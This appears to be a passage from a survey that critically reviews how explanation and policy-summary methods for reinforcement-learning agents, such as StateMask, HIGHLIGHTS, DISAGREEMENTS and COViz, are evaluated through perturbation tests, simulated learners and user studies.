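Researchers can test how well a selection method works on a particular agent with only that agent and a simulator. Arithmetic can't show this, though it can show how a summary might mislead. Perturbation tests check whether the selected states matter to the agent's reward. Reconstruction tests check whether a simulated learner can work out the rest of the policy from the examples.

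### Randomising the agent's actions

Guo and colleagues introduced a perturbation test with EDGE, and Cheng and colleagues adapted it for StateMask. Their version works as follows:

1. They record a game, and the explanation method scores every step.
2. They mark the highest-scoring steps, such as the top 10 percent, and find the longest unbroken run of marked steps.
3. They replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
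4. They make the agent act at random for the length of the run.
5. The agent follows its own policy again until the game ends.
6. They compare the reward with that of the original game.

The fidelity score is

log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the game. It compares the share of the possible reward that changed with the share of steps that the researchers altered. If 6 percent of the steps account for 6 percent of the possible change, the score is 0. If they account for 45 percent, it is log 7.5, or about 2. EDGE used the opposite sign, so lower scores were better.

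Using the longest run can distort comparisons between methods. Suppose a game has 200 steps and each method marks 20 of them. One method's longest run is 12 steps, and randomising it changes the reward by 45 percent of the maximum, for a score of 2.0. Another method's longest run is only 2 steps, and randomising it changes the reward by 10 percent. The second method scores higher, at log 10, or 2.3, although its run affected the reward less and the test ignored 18 of its 20 steps. In RICE, Cheng and colleagues instead slide a window along the game and randomise the actions where the average importance is highest. This avoids the problem if every method gets a window of the same width.

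In games that an agent simply wins or loses, the random actions may not change the result, in which case d is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Averaging the scores of individual games, as the StateMask description suggests, therefore fails unless those games receive special treatment. RICE averages the changes in reward before taking the logarithm.

The formula uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so a step counts as important even if random actions improve the result. This helps find an agent's mistakes, since a step where its action lost the game should rank highly.

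### Results in games and simulators

Guo and colleagues first checked EDGE's fidelity on Atari games and games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Cheng and colleagues then compared StateMask with EDGE and two methods that use value estimates. Their ten tasks included Pong, StarCraft II, DouDizhu, board games and simulated robots. They explained 500 games per task, marked between 10 and 40 percent of the steps, and repeated each experiment three times. StateMask had the highest fidelity score in every task at every setting.

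A related experiment compares methods by how many games the agent loses when attacked. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general procedure: an attacker makes the agent act badly at the steps a method rates as most critical, and a lower final reward indicates a more accurate method. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell when Cheng and colleagues attacked 10 percent of the steps.

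| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Breakthrough | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10.5 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask's lead is very large in Breakthrough but negligible in Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shootout. In StarCraft II, results varied by 6 to 14 points between repeated runs, so the ranking there is uncertain. The differences also shrink as the attack covers more steps. When it covers 30 percent of them, all four methods cut the StarCraft II win rate by 97 points, presumably because that many bad actions lose the game regardless of when they occur.

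Cheng and colleagues argue that EDGE works poorly on long games, citing its low fidelity scores in DouDizhu and StarCraft II. The attack results only partly support this. Attacks based on EDGE's choices hardly hurt the DouDizhu agent, but the StarCraft II agent lost 70 points.

The two value-based methods are poor substitutes for the measures that policy summaries use. Value-max scores a state by its value, V(s), which is not the same as its importance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this method to the HIGHLIGHTS and critical-states papers, but both papers use differences between Q-values. LazyMDP subtracts the average Q-value from the highest, which is much closer to the critical-states measure. However, several agents did not provide Q-values, so the researchers approximated them, and errors in the approximation may have lowered LazyMDP's scores. None of these results shows how the value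 gap in HIGHLIGHTS would perform.

The StateMask experiments also lack a comparison with randomly chosen steps, which RICE added. Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated robots and on simulations of driving, network defence, cryptocurrency mining and altering malware to evade a detector. In all eight tasks, RICE and StateMask had similar fidelity scores, and both scored higher than random selection. This is the better evidence that the masks find steps that matter, and half of the tasks are neither games nor robot simulations.

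They also retrained agents, starting some of the episodes from selected states. In the driving simulator, the average reward rose from 10.3 to 11.7 with randomly selected states and to 17.0 with states selected by RICE. In network defence, random states lowered the agent's score from −23.6 to −25.9, while RICE's states raised it to −20.0. For a simulated hopping robot, the two kinds of state gave almost the same result, 3,649 and 3,664. Retraining tests importance only indirectly because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, an agent may already act perfectly in a critical state and have nothing left to learn there.

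In the malware task, the mask also helped expose a fault in the reward function. The agent repeated one action several times and received a similar reward each time, but the mask's scores marked only the first use as important. The program was calculating each reward by comparing the new state with the starting state instead of the previous one. After the researchers corrected this and increased the intermediate rewards, a newly trained agent evaded the detector 72 percent of the time, up from 42 percent.

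### What a high fidelity score depends on

StateMask has a built-in advantage in these tests because its mask learns where random actions change the reward, and the tests measure how much random actions change it. EDGE learns only from recordings, and a value gap describes the loss of reward from a single wrong move. A high score for StateMask is therefore good evidence that its training worked, but weaker evidence that it would find the states where a different fault, such as slow reactions, would do the most damage.

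A step's timing can also affect the score. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a point for every step until the pole falls, up to 500. If random actions topple the pole at step 50, the agent loses 450 points, but if they topple it at step 450, it loses only 50. A method that always picked early steps could score well without telling safe situations from dangerous ones. Comparing its choices with random steps from the same part of the game would reveal this flaw.

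Luck can also change the reward. If an opponent plays at random and each side has an even chance of winning, two runs from the same state will have different winners half the time, even if the agent does nothing unusual. Replaying the game without the random actions would show how much of the change is due to luck.

As with a single forced action, some of the lost reward may also come from the agent's poor play in the unfamiliar states that follow.

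A perturbation test measures only whether the selected states matter to reward. Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people to watch videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps highlighted and pick the method that best matched their intuition. For a near-optimal agent, 71 percent chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59 percent did. This shows that the selected steps look sensible to people, but participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do.

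### Other measures called fidelity

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) describes a method in which several agents train in parallel and tell each other which states they have found to be critical. It reports "fidelity between agents" of 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.87 for StateMask, EDGE and the two value-based methods. This number measures how similarly the agents behave when they share critical states. Agents can agree with each other and all be wrong about which states matter, so this measure can't be used to answer any of the three questions about a summary. It also can't be compared with StateMask's own fidelity score, which is a logarithm and can be negative or well above 1.

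Maliha and Hougen also ran a perturbation test in which the agent took random actions at the steps each method rated as critical. In Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and a motorway simulator, this reduced the reward by 15 to 16 percent with MAGIC-MASK and by 10 to 15 percent with the other methods. Maliha and Hougen explain that a larger drop indicates a better choice of states, so the figures favour MAGIC-MASK, but their text contradicts the figures by describing its drop as the smallest.

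A more serious weakness of the comparison is that MAGIC-MASK is part of an agent's training, and the researchers trained separate agents for the other methods. A larger drop may therefore mean that the MAGIC-MASK agents cope less well with random actions, not that the method chose better states. The other methods' scores are also strangely uniform. For example, StateMask's fidelity between agents is 0.78 in all four environments, which range from a board game to motorway traffic.

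Researchers who imitate a policy with a simpler model, called a surrogate, use the word "fidelity" differently. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. A surrogate with 95 percent fidelity can still choose a different action from the policy in every state where a mistake is fatal.

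### Ranking traces by how well the agent did

Clifford F and colleagues tested whether their trajectory-importance measure picked out good runs. They collected traces throughout the training of two agents, so the data included both clumsy early runs and skilled later ones. They ranked the traces with each version of the measure and averaged the results of the top five.

| Measure | LunarLander reward | LunarLander steps | Acrobot steps |
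|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap alone | 117 | 1,000 | 70.0 |
| Gap × closeness to goal (V-Goal) | 207 | 319 | 68.8 |
| Gap × closeness to goal, scaled by range | 121 | 1,000 | 70.0 |
| Gap × advantage over average action | 188 | 433 | 70.0 |
| Gap × decisiveness (entropy) | 121 | 871 | 73.2 |

In LunarLander, the five traces that the value gap ranked highest all reached the 1,000-step limit. V-Goal's top five traces showed much shorter and more successful landings. In Acrobot, where fewer steps are better, V-Goal's advantage was about one step, which is too small to mean much with only five traces per measure.

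The LunarLander result does not show that closeness to the goal made the difference. Another version also uses the state's value to represent closeness, but it rescales that value between the lowest and highest values instead of dividing it by the final one. This version did hardly better than the value gap alone, so the improvement depends on how the researchers scaled the values. The version that uses the chosen action's advantage over the average did nearly as well as V-Goal without measuring closeness to the goal.

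Success in this experiment meant finding the traces with the best outcomes. Sorting the recorded traces by reward would do this perfectly, so the experiment is a weak test of an importance measure. A summary of the five best landings would also hide how often the agent crashes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the traces represent the agent's typical behaviour, or whether its decisions in them mattered more than its decisions elsewhere.

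### Choosing examples for a simulated learner

Another kind of test starts from the person watching the agent. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted passengers to be able to predict what a self-driving car would do in situations they had not seen. They assumed that a passenger infers from watching the car how it weighs safety against efficiency, and uses this to predict what it will do. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features such as its distance from other vehicles, and the passenger has to learn the weights θ*.

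The method searches for driving situations E₁, …, Eₙ that maximise

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ),

the probability that the passenger assigns to the correct weights after seeing the car's best trajectory ξᵢ in each situation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any candidate θ is proportional to P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ). A car that changes lanes on an empty road gives the passenger almost no information, because cautious and aggressive cars would do the same. A car that brakes and merges behind another vehicle reveals much more.

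The number of examples a summary needs depends on how its viewer reasons. Suppose a passenger thinks a car is equally likely to be aggressive, moderate or cautious. The car has room to merge in front of another vehicle, but brakes and merges behind it, which only a cautious car would do. A learner that reasons perfectly rules out the other two styles and needs no further examples. A real passenger may be less sure. If they consider this behaviour a fifth as likely from either an aggressive or a moderate car as from a cautious one, the probability they give to "cautious" rises from 33 percent to 71 percent after this example, and to 93 percent after a second of the same strength.

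Huang and colleagues compared perfect inference with several approximate models. Some rule out a set of weights only if the trajectory it would produce is far enough from the one shown. Others never rule it out, but assign it a lower probability as the distance grows. Distance can mean a difference in reward, in the car's path, or in its general strategy, such as merging in front or behind.

The algorithm adds one example at a time, choosing the one that most increases the probability of the correct weights, and stops at ten examples or when no example helps. This greedy procedure is close to the best possible for learners that rule out candidates and start with no preference among them. An example can only remove wrong candidates, so adding one never makes the summary worse.

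In the user study, examples chosen using one approximate model of the viewer helped people anticipate the car significantly better than examples chosen for a viewer who infers perfectly. The other approximate models did no better than perfect inference. People also did better when the examples covered more of the car's strategies, and the best results came from combining an approximate model with a rule that encouraged full coverage.

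### Imitation and inferred rewards

Lage and colleagues studied what happens when a summary is given to a different kind of learner from the one it was built for. They built some summaries for a learner that imitates the agent and others for one that infers its rewards, then tested both kinds of summary on both learners.

The imitating learner treats states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. It predicts actions for states outside the summary by spreading the summary's actions along these links. An algorithm builds the summary by repeatedly adding the state and action that leave the fewest wrong predictions for the other states.

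The other learner uses inverse reinforcement learning. Each choice the agent makes limits what its rewards can be. If the agent takes action a in state s instead of a′, the feature weights w must satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter after taking a. For example, if going left leads to three blue tiles and going right leads to one blue tile and two red ones, an agent that goes left must value blue at least as much as red. The algorithm looks for a small set of traces that imposes the same limits as the whole policy, and fills any remaining places with random traces.

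The experiments used three simulated environments:

- In a 9-by-9 grid world, the colour of each tile determined its reward, from −100 to 100.
- A small Pac-Man maze contained one pellet and one ghost, which always moved towards the player.
- In a simulation of HIV treatment, the agent saw six biomarkers and decided whether to give each of two drugs.

Summaries contained 24 states for the grid world and HIV, and 12 for Pac-Man. Lage and colleagues repeated the experiment 75 times with different random starting points. When each learner received a summary built for it, the imitation learner predicted the agent's actions more accurately in Pac-Man and HIV, and the reward-inferring learner was more accurate in the grid world. Matching the summary to the learner usually affected accuracy more than the choice of learner did. The main exception was Pac-Man, where the reward-inferring learner did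 about as well with either summary.

For the study with people, they chose one summary of each kind in two of the environments. The table shows how often each simulated learner predicted the agent's action correctly, first in all the states outside the summary and then in the nine states that participants saw.

| Summary built for | Learner | HIV: all | HIV: nine | Grid: all | Grid: nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
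| Imitation | Imitation | 89% | 67% | 63% | 78% |
| Imitation | Reward inference | 44% | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Reward inference | Imitation | 76% | 33% | 24% | 11% |
| Reward inference | Reward inference | 91% | 78% | 91% | 100% |

In the grid world, each learner does little better than guessing when its summary was built for the other learner. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. In the HIV domain, the mismatch does less damage overall than in the nine test states the researchers selected. With a summary built for reward inference, the imitating learner correctly predicts 76 percent of all actions, but only 33 percent of those in the nine test states.

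Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, looked for summaries that work for both learners. They found none in the grid world, where each summary worked well only for the learner it was built for. In Pac-Man and HIV, summaries built for reward inference helped the imitating learner more if they used short traces, of two steps in Pac-Man and two or three in HIV. Shorter traces spread the same number of states over more situations, which may be why they help a learner that relies on similarity. A designer who doesn't know how viewers reason might therefore prefer short traces, although the HIGHLIGHTS approach uses long ones to provide context.

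Reconstruction tests check whether the rest of a policy can be inferred from a summary, but the result holds only for the learner that the researchers assume. Accuracy also counts every state equally, even though mistakes do more harm in some states than in others, so Lage and colleagues also measured how much reward the reconstructed policy would lose. In the HIV task, the imitating learner predicted relatively few actions correctly from a summary made of four-step traces, but its policy earned nearly as much reward as the original. Most of its errors must have been in states where the choice of treatment made little difference.

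Lage and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on summaries chosen by value gap, so their results don't show how well HIGHLIGHTS represents a policy. A learner that imitates the agent might gain little from seeing five narrow escapes, but one that infers the agent's reward could learn from them how strongly the agent avoids being caught.

### Checking the simulated learners against people

Lage and colleagues tested directly whether people learn to predict the agent's actions, and also asked participants how they had made their choices. In the HIV task, 78 percent described comparing each case with similar examples, and only one person described working out what a treatment was for. Participants predicted correctly 45 percent of the time with the summary built for imitation and 33 percent with the one built for reward inference. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to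 about one question in nine.

Participants who saw the second summary answered 33 percent of the questions correctly. A simulated learner that imitates also got 33 percent, but one that infers rewards got 78 percent on the same questions. A designer who assumed that people infer rewards would therefore have expected the summary to do well. A high reconstruction score can be badly misleading if researchers assume the wrong learner.

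In the grid world, the choice of summary made no significant difference. Among participants, 27 percent (20 people) described inferring a goal and 15 percent (11 people) described imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who described a goal predicted correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who described imitation. But both groups were small, and people wrote their descriptions after making the predictions. Participants who understood the task better may have both predicted more accurately and found it easier to describe a goal. Even among those who described a goal, the summary built for reward inference didn't help more than the other.

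People also noticed different features than the simulated learners did. Some grid-world participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile colour. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts instead of the individual biomarkers. Noticing different features may have reduced people's accuracy, but it may also explain why, with mismatched summaries, grid-world participants did better than the simulated learners, which got only 11 to 22 percent right. Because people differed so much even within one task, Lage and colleagues suggest involving users in selecting examples instead of relying on one fixed model of how users reason.

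## User studies of telling agents apart

The simplest way to test a summary on people is to ask them which of two agents plays better. The correct answer is the agent with the higher average score, and guessing is right half the time. In other studies, people say what they think an agent is trying to achieve, and researchers check their answers against the rewards it was trained on.

### Picking the better Pac-Man player

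Amir and Amir ran two experiments with their weak, medium and strong Pac-Man agents. The first, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with random traces and with the opening of the agent's play. The second, with 48 participants, replaced the openings with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Every participant saw each pair of agents under each of the three methods and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. The videos hid the score, and each correct choice earned 10 cents.

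The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so someone who is right 60 percent of the time has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. An odds ratio divides the odds under one method by the odds under another. The size of the improvement also depends on how often people choose correctly with the weaker method, so the table converts three of the experiments' odds ratios into percentages for three possible starting rates.

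| Correct with the weaker method | Odds ratio 2.38 | Odds ratio 4.2 | Odds ratio 12.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 61% | 74% | 89% |
| 60% | 78% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

In the first experiment, the odds ratio for HIGHLIGHTS was 12.09 against the openings, which made the strongest agent look reckless, but only 2.38 against random traces. Amir and Amir class odds ratios between 1.5 and 3 as small effects. The advantage over random traces was significant only for the middle-difficulty pair, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir suggest that random traces are enough to tell the weakest and strongest agents apart because they differ so much, while the two weakest are hard to tell apart with any summary.

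The second experiment gave stronger results. HIGHLIGHTS beat random traces on all three pairs, with an overall odds ratio of 3.06, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat them with an odds ratio of 5.15. On the hardest pair, the two weakest agents, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat HIGHLIGHTS, with an odds ratio of 4.2. People had done better on that pair with HIGHLIGHTS in the first experiment, so unusually poor results with it in the second may have inflated this ratio. The difference was still significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data. They found no significant difference between the two algorithms on the other pairs.

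When participants explained their choices on the hardest pair, they often mentioned a clip in which the ghosts caught the weaker agent or one in which the stronger agent ate ghosts, so a single clip can decide the result. The random summaries varied between participants, but everyone seems to have seen the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of each agent. The significance tests account for differences between viewers, but not for the chance that another run of the algorithm would have left out such a clip.

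### Showing both agents in the same situation

If two agents both handle the most important states well, their separate summaries may look almost the same. Amitai and Amir therefore compared HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each agent with DISAGREEMENTS, which shows two agents acting differently from the same state. They randomly assigned 74 people to one of the two methods and asked them to pick the better player from each pair of Frogger agents. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent that was worse at perceiving approaching cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the expert's training averaged 50,000.

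People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS on all three pairs. In an earlier version of the paper, Amitai and Amir report effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) of 0.49 for each of the two pairs that included the expert and 0.24 for the other pair. This correlation is the probability that a random person from the DISAGREEMENTS group scores higher than a random person from the other group, minus the probability that they score lower. When each answer is either right or wrong, it equals the difference between the groups' success rates, so the improvements were about 49 and 24 percentage points.

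These are large effects, but part of the gap may be due to the one HIGHLIGHTS clip that made the expert seem indecisive. The experiment also had no random traces for comparison. The average scores come from only ten games per agent, which may be too few to show that an agent with 55,000 points is better than one with 50,000.

In a second experiment, 45 people used both methods to judge which traits were stronger in pairs of driving agents. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on one of the two pairs (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane. DISAGREEMENTS also produced a misleading summary. One agent had learned to drive fast while leaving plenty of room in front, but in some of the clips its lane was empty, so it could go faster than the other car and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. People did worse on that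 question with DISAGREEMENTS, but not significantly.

DISAGREEMENTS selects states where the agents differ and puts both agents on one screen, so either feature could explain its success. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) kept the side-by-side display and varied the situation it showed. Their 280 participants corrected the mistakes of an agent that had to collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a grid world. After each of five rounds, a program proposed the ready-made policy that best matched the corrections, and most participants decided whether to adopt it. One group saw the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically.

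The group that saw the largest difference was best at judging which policy scored higher on average over 18 boards, and significantly better than the other two groups that saw a comparison. The choice of situation matters even when both policies are on screen together. When an update had made the agent worse, this group judged it correctly 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent, which is below chance, for the group that saw the familiar board. Participants apparently tended to assume that their corrections had helped, even though the instructions warned that an update could do harm. The familiar board was more useful for judging which policy did better on that particular board. When the update was an improvement, people who saw the familiar board were right about this 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for those who saw the largest difference.

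The program used the same scoring rule to select the board and to determine the correct answers. A developer who has such a rule could just tell users which policy has the higher average score. DISAGREEMENTS uses the agents' own value estimates, so it doesn't need an agreed scoring rule, but errors in those estimates can affect it. Showing the board with the largest difference can also mislead users. If a new policy gains 8 points on one board and loses 1 point on each of the other 17, it is worse overall, but users see only the board where it does better.

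### Adding saliency maps

Huber and colleagues tested whether people understand an agent better if they also see which parts of the screen influence its decisions. They divided 133 people into four groups, who saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random traces, with or without a green saliency map over the video. Because a single random summary could be unusually good or bad, they made ten and distributed them among the participants.

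The three agents played Atari Pac-Man using neural networks. One learned from the normal score, one received rewards only for eating power pellets, and one received an extra penalty for being caught. As in the earlier experiments, participants chose which of two agents should play for them. The table shows how often they chose the one with the higher score.

| Traces | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
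|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than random traces without saliency maps (rank-biserial correlation 0.30), but not with them (0.13). Adding the maps raised the success rate by 11 points with random traces, which was close to significant (p = 0.062), and by almost nothing with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

Participants also selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for objects connected with the agent's goal or with the information it used, and lost points for others. Without saliency maps, the average score was 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 1.5 with random traces (correlation 0.34). With maps, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73 (correlation 0.58). The difference was larger with maps mainly because people who saw random traces scored lower with maps than without. Huber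 and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped these people and obtained a p-value of 0.965. A test for harm would have given about 0.035 on the same data. Since nobody had predicted harm and the study included many comparisons, this is only weak evidence that the maps confused people.

The maps may have helped people describe strategies in their own words. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, these descriptions scored 2.13 on average when the video included maps and 1.50 when it didn't, but the effect was small (a correlation of 0.195) and not statistically significant. The improvement came mostly from people noticing that the agents paid attention to the area around Pac-Man.

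Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the maps. A moving overlay is hard to follow, and people without training can easily misread it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention covered much of the screen, when it had not yet learned what was important. The maps also barely depended on which action the network was evaluating, so a viewer could learn roughly where the agent was looking but not why it turned left instead of right.

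The scoring of the object task also has a problem. The researchers based the correct answers largely on each agent's rewards, but the maps suggested that the agents did not look directly at the objects they were pursuing. A participant who read a map accurately could therefore have lost points for it.

### Splitting the expected reward by source

Reward decomposition shows what the agent expects to gain from each action and where the reward will come from. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each source of reward c and chooses the action with the highest total:

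Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

For example, if a car's expected reward for moving right is 12 points, 9 might come from driving in the right-hand lane, 2 from changing lanes and 1 from speed. A bar chart of these numbers shows which rewards favor that move. The agent has to learn the decomposition during training, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished agent that has learned only total Q-values.

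Septon and colleagues tested these charts in a driving simulator (127 participants after screening) and in Pac-Man (159). The four groups saw either HIGHLIGHTS or randomly sampled states, with or without the charts. For each pair of reward sources, such as speed and changing lanes, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent.

People who saw the charts did significantly better in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS alone beat random sampling in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the driving simulator. When people had the charts, the choice of states made no significant difference overall. Septon and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes, but they give success rates for two difficult cases, where the agent had only a slight preference.

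| Explanation | Driving: speed over lane changes | Pac-Man: blue ghosts over normal pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with charts | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with charts | 55% | 31% |

They take these figures as a sign that combining HIGHLIGHTS with the charts can help in hard cases. But with three possible answers, guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. No group beat that in the Pac-Man case, and only the groups with charts did in the driving case. People who saw random clips did much worse than chance, so the clips must have led many of them to a wrong answer. An agent that prioritizes catching ghosts still spends much of the game eating ordinary pellets, so a typical clip will show that.

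The comparison between charts and clips has two further weaknesses. First, the charts came with still images while the other groups watched videos, so the groups differed in more than the presence of a chart. Second, in Pac-Man the researchers determined what each agent preferred by examining its Q-values and actions over several games. The charts displayed Q-values from the same agents, so they gave participants information similar to what the researchers had used to determine the correct answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well.

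### Combining expected rewards with alternative outcomes

COViz videos show what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. Amitai and colleagues combined these videos with reward charts and asked people which of two reward sources a driving agent favored. In their first study, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each of 49 participants saw three kinds, each with a different agent. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

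| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward charts | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward charts | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with the charts was significantly better than using either alone. The reported test statistics imply rank-biserial correlations of about 0.62 against COViz and 0.51 against the charts in the first study, and 0.51 and 0.36 in the second. COViz and the charts did not differ significantly.

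Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but this can't explain the same result in the first study. A more serious problem is that people who saw only the charts were shown expected rewards only for the agent's chosen action, while the combined version also showed those for the alternative. Seeing both sets of bars could reveal the agent's priorities even without a video. To find out what the video contributes, the researchers would need a group that saw both sets of bars and no video.

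Amitai and colleagues say that COViz and the charts each beat guessing even when used alone. This is correct if participants had a third option, that the agent was indifferent, as they did in the experiments of Septon and colleagues. If they had only two options, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and only COViz and the charts together did better than that.

### Confidence and satisfaction

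People who use a summary to choose an agent also need to know how far to trust their own judgement, and participants' confidence did not always match their accuracy. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, participants were less accurate and less confident with the openings than with HIGHLIGHTS on two of the three pairs. In the second experiment, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random traces on every pair, but no more confident on any of them. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest and easiest pairs, but of those two, they were more accurate only on the hardest. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

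Later studies found the same mismatch between participants' performance and their ratings. DISAGREEMENTS raised success rates by up to 49 points without significantly changing confidence or satisfaction. In the first COViz study, people who saw only the summary gave the fewest correct answers but the highest average satisfaction rating, though the differences between groups were not significant. Their average was 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.29 for the combination. In the second study, participants answered most accurately with the combination, but 53 percent ranked it last and 57 percent ranked COViz first. Some found the combination confusing, and Amitai and colleagues suspect that it demanded too much attention.

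Participants' ratings sometimes agree with their performance. In Huber and colleagues' strategy task, participants were more satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with random traces (3.63 versus 3.17 on a five-point scale) and also performed better with it.

Average confidence is a crude measure because two methods can produce the same average confidence and accuracy even if only one lets people know when to seek more evidence. For example, people might feel sure of half their answers with either method. With the first, they might be right 90 percent of the time when they feel sure and 50 percent when they don't, while with the second they might be right 70 percent of the time regardless.

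Solomon and colleagues measured trust by having participants choose, after the five rounds, whether the agent or they themselves would play for a monetary bonus. In the group that saw the boards with the largest differences, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who chose to play themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this advantage, averaging 4.90 in this group and 4.98 in the group that saw the familiar board, whose members had misjudged more than half of the harmful updates.

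### From choosing an agent to predicting it

Some participants in Amir and Amir's study chose a Pac-Man agent because it had cleared more of the screen. That is a sensible way to judge the agent's score, but it doesn't help predict its next move. Amir and Amir propose action prediction as a further test.

A viewer may also be able to predict two agents well without being able to choose between them. Suppose two agents take the same action in 95 of 100 equally common states, and one of them is much better in the other five. Someone who has learned only their shared behaviour can predict either agent at least 95 percent of the time but can't tell which is better. A viewer who has seen only the five disagreements may choose correctly but know little about what the agents do elsewhere. A DISAGREEMENTS summary consists of such states and the moments around them, so its success in helping people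 choose is weak evidence that it would help them predict.

Knowing an agent's goals is more useful for prediction. If a car prioritizes the right-hand lane over speed, a viewer can expect it to move right when that lane is free. But this only works if the agent is good at achieving its goals. The Frogger agent with limited vision learned from the same rewards as the expert and scored half as much. A viewer who correctly worked out its rewards would expect it to avoid cars, and would be wrong whenever it failed to detect one. Viewers also may not reason from goals, since Lage and colleagues found that people infer policies differently in different tasks.

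Still, the two kinds of understanding may often improve together. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people both to choose an agent and to identify what mattered to its strategy, and the two effects were similar in size when there were no saliency maps. *From Actions to Words*, which compares written summaries with video, uses a task that comes closer to prediction. Participants receive a summary and pick which of three videos, each about 20 seconds long, shows the same agent. They must recognise the agent's behaviour in new footage, but they don't have to predict what it will do.

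## User studies of predicting the agent and knowing when to intervene

Huang and colleagues meant critical states to help people who supervise a robot and may have to take over from it. To do that well, supervisors have to predict where the robot will go wrong. The researchers ran two experiments, one with Pong and one with a driving simulator, to test whether seeing a policy's critical states helps.

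### Taking control in Pong

In Huang and colleagues' Pong experiment, 72 participants first looked at six game states and said in which ones it was critical to take a particular action. They agreed on two, in which the paddle had little time to reach the ball. They then learned about a policy, looked at the same six states again, and said for each whether they would take control from the policy.

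What they learned depended on which of six groups they were in. The policies were imaginary. Huang and colleagues put the sets of critical states together by hand, so that each contained at most one error:

- The correct set contained two critical states, with the right action in both.
- The false-negative set left out one of these, which suggested that the policy would miss balls coming from above.
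- Two false-positive sets included a state where the action matters little, one in a weaker form than the other.
- The incorrect-action set included a critical state in which the policy did the wrong thing.
- The baseline group saw no states and read only that the policy wins 95 percent of the time.

The incorrect action had by far the clearest effect. Compared with the correct group, people who saw the incorrect action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often in one of the two critical states (p = 0.05) and in a third, weakly critical state (p < 0.01).

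False negatives and false positives did not significantly change people's ratings. People who saw these errors tended to take control more often in the two critical states, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The result for false negatives matters most for policy summaries, because an omission may be a viewer's only clue that the agent fails to recognise a danger. Huang and colleagues suspect that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. The experiment was also small, with about 12 people in each group, so even a true difference of 1.2 standard deviations would reach significance only 80 percent of the time.

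People who saw the correct set tended to take control less than people who knew only the win rate. Almost half of them still took control in a critical state after watching the policy act correctly in a similar state.

### Appropriate trust

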